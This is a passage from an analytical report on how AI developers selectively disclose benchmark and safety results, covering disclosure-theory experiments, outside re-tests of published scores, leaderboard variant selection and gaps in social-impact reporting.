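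A firm that selects its results may do best to publish some bad ones. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender's best strategy is approximately to claim, if it can, that things are better than they are, and then publish the evidence readers would expect if the claim were true. If a model passes 12 of 20 safety tests, publishing only the 12 passes might look suspicious, but including three of the eight failures makes the results look like the complete record of a model that passes 80% of the time.

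### How a company differs from a person who posts

Someone deciding whether to post about a bad week is also choosing between disclosure and silence. But friends have no list of what should have happened that week, and they rarely assume the worst if they hear nothing. A company's situation differs in several other ways:

- Many people write and approve what a company publishes, often including lawyers. Each of them may have a reason to cut a result, but each is also someone who knows about it and might object or leak it. Most disclosure models treat the firm as a single decision-maker, so they don't show which effect is stronger.
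- Outsiders can repeat many of a company's tests, at least on models they have access to. Nobody can repeat someone else's holiday to see whether it was as good as it looked.
- A company may be liable for false statements. This discourages exaggeration more than selection, since leaving out a bad result is usually safer than lying about it. Lawsuits over omissions push the other way, and Grossman feared they could push too far. He argued that sellers of securities, who must disclose every material fact, protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers struggle to find what matters.
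- Investors put a price on what they read. The models usually assume that managers want a high price now, which is most realistic for a company about to raise money.
- Rivals can use what a company reveals. They can also publish their own comparison on the benchmark it left out, which friends seldom do to each other's holiday photos.
- Candour can pay. Smith reports that managers often disclose bad news, and cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) which found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often they forecast it. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear being sued for delay. People can earn trust by being frank too, but an AI company expects to publish system cards for years and has more reason to plan for it.

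Most of these differences make hiding a bad result riskier for a company than for a person. The main exceptions are rivals who can profit from what a bad result reveals and investors who care about today's share price. Companies may not hide less, though, because they also have more money at stake.

### Where the explanations disagree

There are three explanations of what a developer might do with a bad result. The first is impression management, psychologists' term for people's efforts to control how others see them. Applied to companies, it predicts that they will hide or soften failures generally, whether or not readers expect the results. The second, disclosure theory, predicts less hiding where readers expect a test or can repeat it. The third is that a developer wants a reputation for candour, which predicts that it will publish some failures prominently, including ones nobody would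 have noticed were missing.

| Bad result | Impression management | Disclosure theory | Reputation for candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a public benchmark that rivals report | Hidden or softened | Usually published | Published |
| On a private test that outsiders don't know about | Hidden | Usually hidden | Sometimes published, and prominently |
| Less bad than an outsider's published test suggests | Played down | Published in reply | Published, with the outsider's finding acknowledged |

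Impression management and disclosure theory both predict that developers will hide bad results on private tests, so finding that they do wouldn't show which theory is right. We can distinguish the theories by comparing how often developers leave out poor scores on famous benchmarks, which readers expect to see, with how often they leave out poor scores on tests readers don't know about. Similar rates would favour impression management, while a much lower rate for the famous benchmarks would favour disclosure theory.

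Candour is harder to identify, because a developer may publish a few failures to make a selected set of results look complete. In its short safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. This could be candour, or it could equally be what disclosure theory predicts if readers were expecting that comparison.

The seriousness of the failures a developer publishes may help distinguish the threshold models from an effort to build a reputation for candour. In the threshold models, a firm publishes slightly disappointing results and hides the worst ones. A developer building a reputation for candour should sometimes publish the worst ones too. The clearest evidence of this would be a serious failure on a private test that the developer reported near the top of its system card, with no law requiring it to and no reason to think the news was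 about to leak.

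## Experiments on withholding and on how readers take silence

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter knows every result a participant could have disclosed, including those withheld. Economists have used such experiments to test whether people with bad results stay silent and whether readers assume the worst when they do, as the unraveling argument requires.

### Hiding a low number

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) paired a sender with a receiver. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or send nothing, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the actual number.

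Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, repeated the game with 60 students at the University of Maryland, who played 50 rounds without learning the result of any round. The payoffs closely followed the original ones. If the receiver guessed g and the true number was n, the sender got 110 − 20(5 − g)^1.4 points and the receiver got 110 − 20|n − g|^1.4. The sender therefore earned 110 points from a guess of 5, earned 57 from a guess of 3 and lost 29 from a guess of 1.

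This game meets almost every condition for unraveling. A sender who hides a low number can't be protecting a trade secret and has little reason to be embarrassed, since the computer drew the number at random and the players were anonymous.

Jin and colleagues found that senders still disclosed high numbers and hid low ones, and Farina and Leccese got similar rates. In the repeat, senders hid 94% of the 1s, 71% of the 2s, 28% of the 3s, 8% of the 4s and 5% of the 5s. The hidden numbers averaged 1.79, but receivers' guesses averaged 2.25. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. Receivers were therefore suspicious of silence, but they lowered their guesses by only 62% as much as they should have.

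Given those guesses, senders earned more by hiding a 1 or a 2 but not by hiding a 3, so senders who hid a 3 were making a mistake too. Jin and colleagues asked senders what they thought receivers would guess, and found that their answers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. People in this game seem to hide bad results largely because they expect receivers to guess too high, which is closer to the economists' account of withholding than to the psychologists'.

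Feedback made a large difference. When Jin and colleagues let participants see the outcomes of earlier rounds, senders disclosed more as the session went on. Disclosure was closest to complete when participants also swapped roles, so that receivers had themselves decided what to hide. Readers of a launch announcement rarely find out what a missing score was, and they have probably never written an announcement themselves. Rival developers write their own announcements and are better able to find out the missing scores.

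### A blank beside a good number

System cards report many results, so readers usually see some scores and not others. Farina and Leccese ran a second version of the game, with another 60 students, to test whether seeing one number makes receivers more suspicious about a missing one. Each sender had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed both. A receiver who saw only a 5 ought to wonder why the sender hid the other number.

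Senders expected receivers to think this way. On average, they predicted that receivers would guess 1.75 for a number hidden beside a disclosed one, and 1.97 when they hid both. They also disclosed more bad news than senders with a single number, showing 33% of their 1s and 2s compared with 17% for single-number senders. Still, in 37% of rounds they showed only one of their two numbers, and in 87% of those rounds the hidden number was lower than or equal to the one they showed.

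Receivers did not become more suspicious. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, higher than in the one-number game, although the hidden numbers averaged only 1.87. By the same measure as before, they made 37% of the necessary correction. Senders had disclosed more because they feared receivers would be more suspicious, and without feedback they never learned otherwise. A company that studies how customers react to its announcements might learn that they are less suspicious than it feared.

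### Showing the best few of many

A launch announcement usually has no visible gaps, because the developer fills the available space with good scores. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this case with 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D. The red urn had 45% As and 10% Ds, and the yellow urn had 10% As and 45% Ds. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the estimate was higher. The red urn is like a good AI model, and an A is like a good test result, which a bad model will sometimes produce too.

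Both players knew how many balls the sender had drawn and how many the sender could show. After each of the 30 rounds, both saw the colour of the urn and every ball. The results below are for the last 15 rounds, after participants had had time to learn. The last two columns give the correlation between the receiver's estimate and the urn's true colour, for the actual receivers and for an ideal receiver who knew how senders behaved on average.

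| Balls drawn | Balls the sender could show | Share of places left empty | Receivers' average overestimate (percentage points) | Correlation, actual receivers | Correlation, ideal receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 7 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 12 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1 | 0% | 10 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 37% | 5 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3 | 5% | 5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 3 | 3% | 12 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

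Senders left about a third of the places empty when they had no spare balls, but almost none when they had plenty, because they could fill them with something good. A rule against blanks would have changed little in the sessions with plenty of spare balls.

Receivers partly understood this. When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average. When the A came from 50 balls, they put it at 64%. But 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5% of the time. If every sender showed their best ball, an A would be almost no evidence of the urn's color, and the right answer would be about 50%. Some senders didn't, so the right answer was somewhat higher. Farina and colleagues estimated how much receivers should have marked down equally good-looking evidence when it came from 50 balls. When senders showed one ball, receivers took off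 17 points and should have taken off 26. When senders showed three, receivers took off 28 and should have taken off 43. In both cases they made only about two-thirds of the correction, even though they had seen everything the sender left out in every earlier round.

Selection did not always make receivers worse off, since they learned about as much from the best three balls out of ten as when the sender had only three to show. Ten draws from a red urn include three or more As about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for a yellow urn, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn even if the sender picked them. With 50 draws, a yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time, so three As are almost no evidence of a red one. Similarly, a reader may learn a good deal about a model from six benchmarks chosen from 15, but very little from six chosen from several hundred internal tests.

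A minority of senders showed their best balls only when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held those balls back and often showed their worst. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". They made up 17% of senders in the sessions with three balls out of 50, and earned about a fifth less than the senders who always picked the best. Partners changed at random every round, so no sender could build a reputation for candour. Some people will apparently give up money to avoid misleading a stranger, but it is less clear that they would prevail in a company where several departments have to approve a document.

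### Choosing an AI system on thin information

None of these games involved AI. Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online and gave them three tasks of ten rounds each: judging whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. In every round, participants could decide for themselves or let one of ten simulated AI systems decide, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people get 50% to 60% of such questions right on their own.

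The experiment had a 3 × 2 design with 50 people in each of the six groups. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and participants had either no information or partial information about them. A seventh group of 30 people had full information and faced nine poor systems.

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score for each system, of roughly 65% or 90%. All the good systems had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones.
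- With full disclosure, they saw the accuracy score and a rating of the data used to train the system, which together identified every good system.

A poor system with a 90% score resembles a model that does well on a benchmark and badly in real use. But being right only 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question is much worse than tossing a coin, so the experiment probably overstates how much people lose by picking a bad product.

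Partial disclosure didn't change how often people used the AI systems, but it helped them avoid the poor ones. Compared with people who saw only names, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were poor, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were poor, the gain was about 0.3 and not statistically significant. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have found the scores harder to use when more of them were misleading. But part of the decline occurred because high scores became less reliable. The chance that a high score meant a good system was seven in eight with three poor systems, two in three with six, and one in four with nine. With nine poor systems, most people would have done better to ignore the AI, yet those with partial or no information still handed over about a third of their decisions.

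People without any scores also learned little from experience. They were told after every decision whether it had been correct, but they kept overestimating the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimating it when there were six or nine.

Full disclosure raised scores by about three correct answers out of ten compared with no disclosure. With full disclosure, participants could see which system would be right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

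The experimenters, not a real or pretend developer, decided what to reveal in this experiment. They removed the data rating from good and poor systems alike, so a missing rating gave no clue to quality, and suspicious participants had no advantage over trusting ones. The results therefore show how well people use incomplete information about AI, but not whether developers withhold results or whether readers would notice. The games with human senders are better evidence on those two questions, though the senders were students playing for a few dollars.

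### How much of the correction readers make

In theory, selection does little harm on average to readers who fully correct for it. In the invented example at the start, the six published gains averaged 8 points and all 15 results averaged 1.2. A reader who made two-thirds of the needed correction, as the receivers who saw the best of 50 balls did, would estimate the improvement at about 3.5 points, nearly three times the average of all 15 results.

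Readers of AI results may well do worse than the students did. The students knew how many balls the sender had drawn, while readers of a launch announcement don't know how many tests the developer ran. But some readers are specialists who can run the missing benchmark themselves, and their findings may reach everyone else.

Individual readers' errors can also differ widely from the average. Farina and colleagues found that they could account for the receivers' errors by assuming that some people reason correctly about selection and the rest take what they see at face value. If so, an average error of 2.3 points could mean that two readers in three correctly estimate the gain at 1.2 points, while the third believes the full 8.

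## Capability scores at launch: which are shown and whether they hold up

Outsiders don't have a developer's full test list, but they can count the benchmarks in its launch announcements to help judge whether it reports results selectively, and re-run some of them to help judge whether the published scores are exaggerated.

### Which benchmarks developers showed in 2025

Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies. The researchers found 231 different benchmarks across 112 of the models. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most common, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8%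 of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in about a quarter.

If developers chose whichever tests made each new model look good, an obscure test would appear once, when a model happened to do well on it, and disappear when the next model did worse.

Developers that published everything could produce similar counts. Suppose two developers each run 20 benchmarks, five of them the same, and publish all their scores. Of the 35 benchmarks they show between them, 30 (86%) appear for only one developer. There are ordinary reasons for test lists to overlap so little. More than a quarter of the benchmarks in the study came out during 2025, so developers couldn't have used them on models they released earlier in the year. Developers had also made 36 of the benchmarks themselves, wholly or partly, and rivals may never have run those. OpenAI showed ten of its own. A developer's own benchmark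 deserves some extra suspicion, because the developer chose the questions as well as whether to publish the score, but it may measure something that no public test covers.

Baack and colleagues left out system cards because they were studying how companies advertise their models to the public. Some scores missing from an announcement are probably in the system card. This is especially likely for safety tests, since none of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements was about safety.

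If the unraveling argument is right, developers will rarely leave out a poor score on a famous benchmark, because readers will notice. We can't use the AIME 2025 figure as evidence against this, even though it looks like it, because the study didn't cover how the models without a published score would have done. Some of those models may also have been built for speech or images, in which case nobody would expect a maths score.

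Developers also chose how to label each benchmark. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader comparing two models on "reasoning" might therefore be comparing one model's score on a programming test with the other's score on a physics test.

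Developers sometimes explain why they stopped reporting a well-known score. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was the seventh most popular benchmark of 2025. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* presented evidence that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, and recommended that other developers stop reporting it too. This is a good reason to drop a benchmark, though it may not have been OpenAI's motive.

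### Re-running a famous benchmark

The research group Epoch AI checked whether developers' published scores hold up on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared the developer's score with its own. Only Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

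| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

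For each model, Epoch divided the gap by the standard error to get a z-score. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be statistically significant, and the largest was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

Seven separate tests can all miss a small bias that the developers share, but pooling them makes it easier to detect. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, and the average gap is 1.1 points. Adding the seven z values and dividing by the square root of seven gives a combined z of about 1.14. If developers had no bias, a value at least that far from zero would occur about 25% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. These figures are consistent with no exaggeration or with an average of two or three points, but are hard to reconcile with an average of five.

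This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty. A standard error of two or three points is roughly what one gets by treating GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so most of that uncertainty should cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. The slight difference in the developers' favour could therefore be a real effect of about a point.

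Even a real effect of that size wouldn't show that anyone had cheated. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the common software packages for running GPQA Diamond word the questions differently and use different temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same model scored from 74% to 80% in Epoch's tests, depending on the configuration. A developer who tried a few reasonable configurations and kept the best one could easily gain a point.

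GPQA Diamond is also where one would least expect exaggeration. In Baack and colleagues' ranking, it was the most popular benchmark among closed models, whose files the public can't download, and anyone with access to a model can re-run the test cheaply. A developer that inflated its score would take a considerable risk of being caught to gain a few points. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence about benchmarks that few outsiders re-run.

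It also cannot detect selection, because Epoch began with scores that developers had chosen to publish. The one hint of selection in the sample is Mistral's missing score, which Epoch had to fill in from elsewhere. Mistral's model was by far the weakest of the eight, at about 50%. It was also older than most of them, so its age may better explain both its weakness and the missing score.

### Re-tests from 2026

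A larger comparison found a bigger gap. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project for the SPAR research fellowship programme, covered 194 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had each scored the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

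There are several reasons to be careful with this number. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model did much of the matching, only 15 benchmarks had enough data from both sides, and an audit of the method found 27 problems. The same page gives an example with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The scores also came from databases that collect results from many places, and such results can differ widely. Reuel and colleagues found published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Of the 213 results they had for that model, 95% lacked basic settings needed to repeat the test.

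A five-point gap is a real distortion if developers pick the most flattering settings and outsiders use standard ones. But outsiders may also score a model too low because they don't know how to get the best out of it. The database scores don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. Epoch's comparison had controlled settings but covered one benchmark, while Donahue's covered 15 with much less control, so the two findings are compatible.

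The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, has run re-tests that come closer to separating selection from exaggeration. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It then ran a set of nine benchmarks that it had committed to beforehand, so it couldn't pick them according to the results. Its scores for V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were:

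| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% |
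| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro averaged nearly two points more than Opus 4.6 on the five science and mathematics tests, but 13 points less on the other four. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's full set, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The GPQA score held up, but a reader who relied on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks would have overestimated the model.

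This doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid anything. CAISI built PortBench and has not released it, so DeepSeek can't have run it and left out the score. The questions in this part of ARC-AGI-2 aren't public either. V4 Pro may also have done better on public tests because its training included similar material, or the questions themselves. In that case, readers would have expected too much even if DeepSeek had published every score it had. CAISI is also an American agency comparing a Chinese product with American ones. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them to fit the results, but it still decided which ones to include.

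Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported much the same about another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and on a 2026 mathematics competition. Z.ai had also claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have seen, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on that test.

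Z.ai recommended a prompt for mathematics that asked the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used this prompt and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt might have accused Z.ai of inflating its results.

Z.ai published no scores for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, though they would have looked good next to those of its closest competitors. CAISI judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though well below those of the best closed American models. Z.ai may not have run the tests, or may have thought it awkward to advertise skill at hacking.

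### Changing the test, the rival or the number

The tools a model has during a test can change its score by far more than the few points that separate developers' scores from re-tests. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the Arc Prize Foundation created. In its own tests, the foundation got 99.9% when the model had a particularly powerful set of tools, but 63% with the benchmark's standard ones. Both scores were far higher than any other public model's. Whether a reader would think the model had solved the benchmark depends on which score they saw.

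OpenAI also changed several numbers after it first published the announcement. Forlini compared archived copies of the page:

| Score in the announcement | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
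| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to about 20 and then to about 15 because OpenAI changed Fable's score. Other changes went against OpenAI's interest. The company raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark by nearly two points each, and doubled its own older model's ExploitBench score, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Because the changes went in both directions, they fit that explanation better than a plan to flatter Astra, although the most prominent early changes did favour the new model.

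Developers can choose which version of a rival's model to compare with their own. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with the original GPT-4, using scores from OpenAI's announcement a year earlier. By the time Opus launched, OpenAI was selling a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Anthropic had added a footnote about higher GPT-4 scores from Microsoft researchers, but many readers still concluded that Opus was well ahead of the current GPT-4.

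A developer can avoid most of these problems by re-running its rivals' models under the same conditions as its own, but few do. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) drew a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, used AI models to record what each contained, and checked the supporting quotations with a script. Only eight of the developers had re-run the rival models under the same conditions as their own.

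The same reports contained 73 claims that a new feature of a model's design or training was an improvement or a novelty, and the developers offered no comparison for 34 of them. It seems more likely that many never made a comparison than that they left out disappointing ones, because a proper comparison usually means training a second model without the new feature, which is expensive. Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run. For the other 36, a reader can't tell whether the developer trained one model or picked the best of several.

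A developer's relationship with a benchmark's creators can also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and OpenAI disclosed it only on the day it announced its o3 model's score. Access to the answers doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but a reader would want to know about it before trusting the score.

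### The best of many versions

OpenAI's announcement for GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means roughly how much the model reasons before it answers. More effort usually produces better answers, so much of the gain from reporting the maximum is real for anyone who pays for the highest setting. But some of it may be luck, as with any report of only the best of several results.

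The best evidence on this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and decide which model to release.

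*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted these private entries using data collected from the site between January and March 2025. It found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Meta then made one model public, which appeared in second place. Outsiders hardly ever learn how many results a developer had to choose from. Here they have a fairly good count, but they don't know what the other variants scored.

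To estimate how much a developer could gain this way, the researchers simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score among them. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The abstract of the conference version leaves out the figure.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, argued that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily and that the spread determined the simulation's result. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points once the model had 3,000 votes.

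The two sides disagree less than it seems from these numbers. If N scores come from the same bell curve, the best will on average be above the mean by about 0.56 standard deviations when N is 2, 1.54 when N is 10, 2.0 when N is 27 and 2.25 when N is 50. Multiplying this figure by the standard deviation in points gives the expected gain. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena's estimate of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5.

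The researchers also ran a real experiment, which gives a third estimate of the spread. They entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the error margins overlapped, and gave the lower score as 1,054. The margins were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation from chance in the voting alone is about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is not unusual.

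| Variants tested | Best score above average (standard deviations) | Gain if the spread is 5 points (implied by LMArena's estimate) | Gain if the spread is 11 points (voting luck in the experiment) | Gain if the spread is 65 points (needed for the simulated 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 | 37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 | 100 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10 | 22 | 130 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 | 146 |

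The first two spreads roughly agree once the number of votes is taken into account. Margins of 21 points correspond to roughly 1,000 votes, and the effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with 3,000 votes the spread would fall from 11 points to about 6, close to LMArena's figure. Luck could therefore have added roughly 10 to 20 points to the best of 27 variants, depending on how many votes each received. This is well short of 100, but in the experiment 17 points were enough to pass four competitors.

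### A better model or a lucky score

Once a model has a thousand votes, luck in the voting can't produce a 65-point spread on a site like this, so the variants would have to differ in how much people like them. A developer that picks the best of ten such models has found a better one, and its users benefit. LMArena made this point in its reply, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

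When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several variants, its lead usually reflects both real differences and luck. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds random error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of ten will look about 22 points better than average. Half of that lead is real, because true differences account for half of the variance. As new visitors vote on the winner, its score should settle about 11 points above the average variant's.

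Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine other models between them. The difference in scores is about 2.2 times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. The developer would have had good reason to prefer the first version, though it should have expected that version's score to fall somewhat.

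LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck. If a model gains 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and receives 2,000 more votes after release, the gain falls to about 7 points when the site pools them all. By then, however, the developer may have put the original score and ranking in its launch announcement. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

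New votes won't lower a model's score if its developer has trained it to please Arena's visitors in particular. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from the site and found relative gains of up to 112% on a related test called ArenaHard, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That criticism of the number seems fair, but a developer that receives thousands of the site's conversations can still learn what its visitors tend to ask and prefer, and tune a model to those preferences.

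Both sides had an interest in the dispute. The researchers ran their experiments through Cohere, which builds competing models, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. Singh and colleagues thought that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Whoever is right, a smaller developer with one model to enter is less likely to get a lucky score than a large one with 27.

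### Ranking a model that nobody could use

The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard was substantially different from the one Meta released to the public. The leaderboard version was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to update its rules.

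According to Forlini, Meta denied that it had boosted its scores artificially, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results. Voters did prefer the experimental model, so its score may have been accurate. It was misleading because people who downloaded Maverick got a different model, and more votes for the experimental version could not have corrected that. By contrast, Maverick's GPQA Diamond score was within the margin of error when Epoch re-ran the test on the released model. One reliable score does not show that a developer's other scores are reliable, even for the same model.

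Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Arena also marks any score from anonymous testing as preliminary until it has enough new votes from after the release. Once a test of a public model has begun, Arena won't stop it, so a developer can't withdraw the model when early votes look bad.

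Unreleased models are still exempt from that last rule. A developer may enter several variants under code names, if the site has capacity, and withdraw any of them at any time. Arena sends the results to the developer privately. The policy doesn't require the developer to tell the public how many variants it tried or what the others scored.

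## Safety tests: what is reported, what is missing and what outsiders saw

Anyone with access to a model can re-run GPQA Diamond on it, but outsiders can't measure how much electricity the developer used to train it, and few can test it without its safeguards. On many safety questions, the developer is the only possible source. Developers also seem to have less commercial reason to answer these questions, since the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 launch announcements included no safety tests. To find what is missing, researchers have counted what developers publish, and a few outsiders have read a private document that the public saw only in part.

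### What developers report about social impacts

Reuel and colleagues scored what developers published about seven effects of their models on society: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as toxic language, differences in how well a model works across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely by third parties. On each topic, a report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. First-party reporting averaged 0.72 and third-party reporting 2.62.

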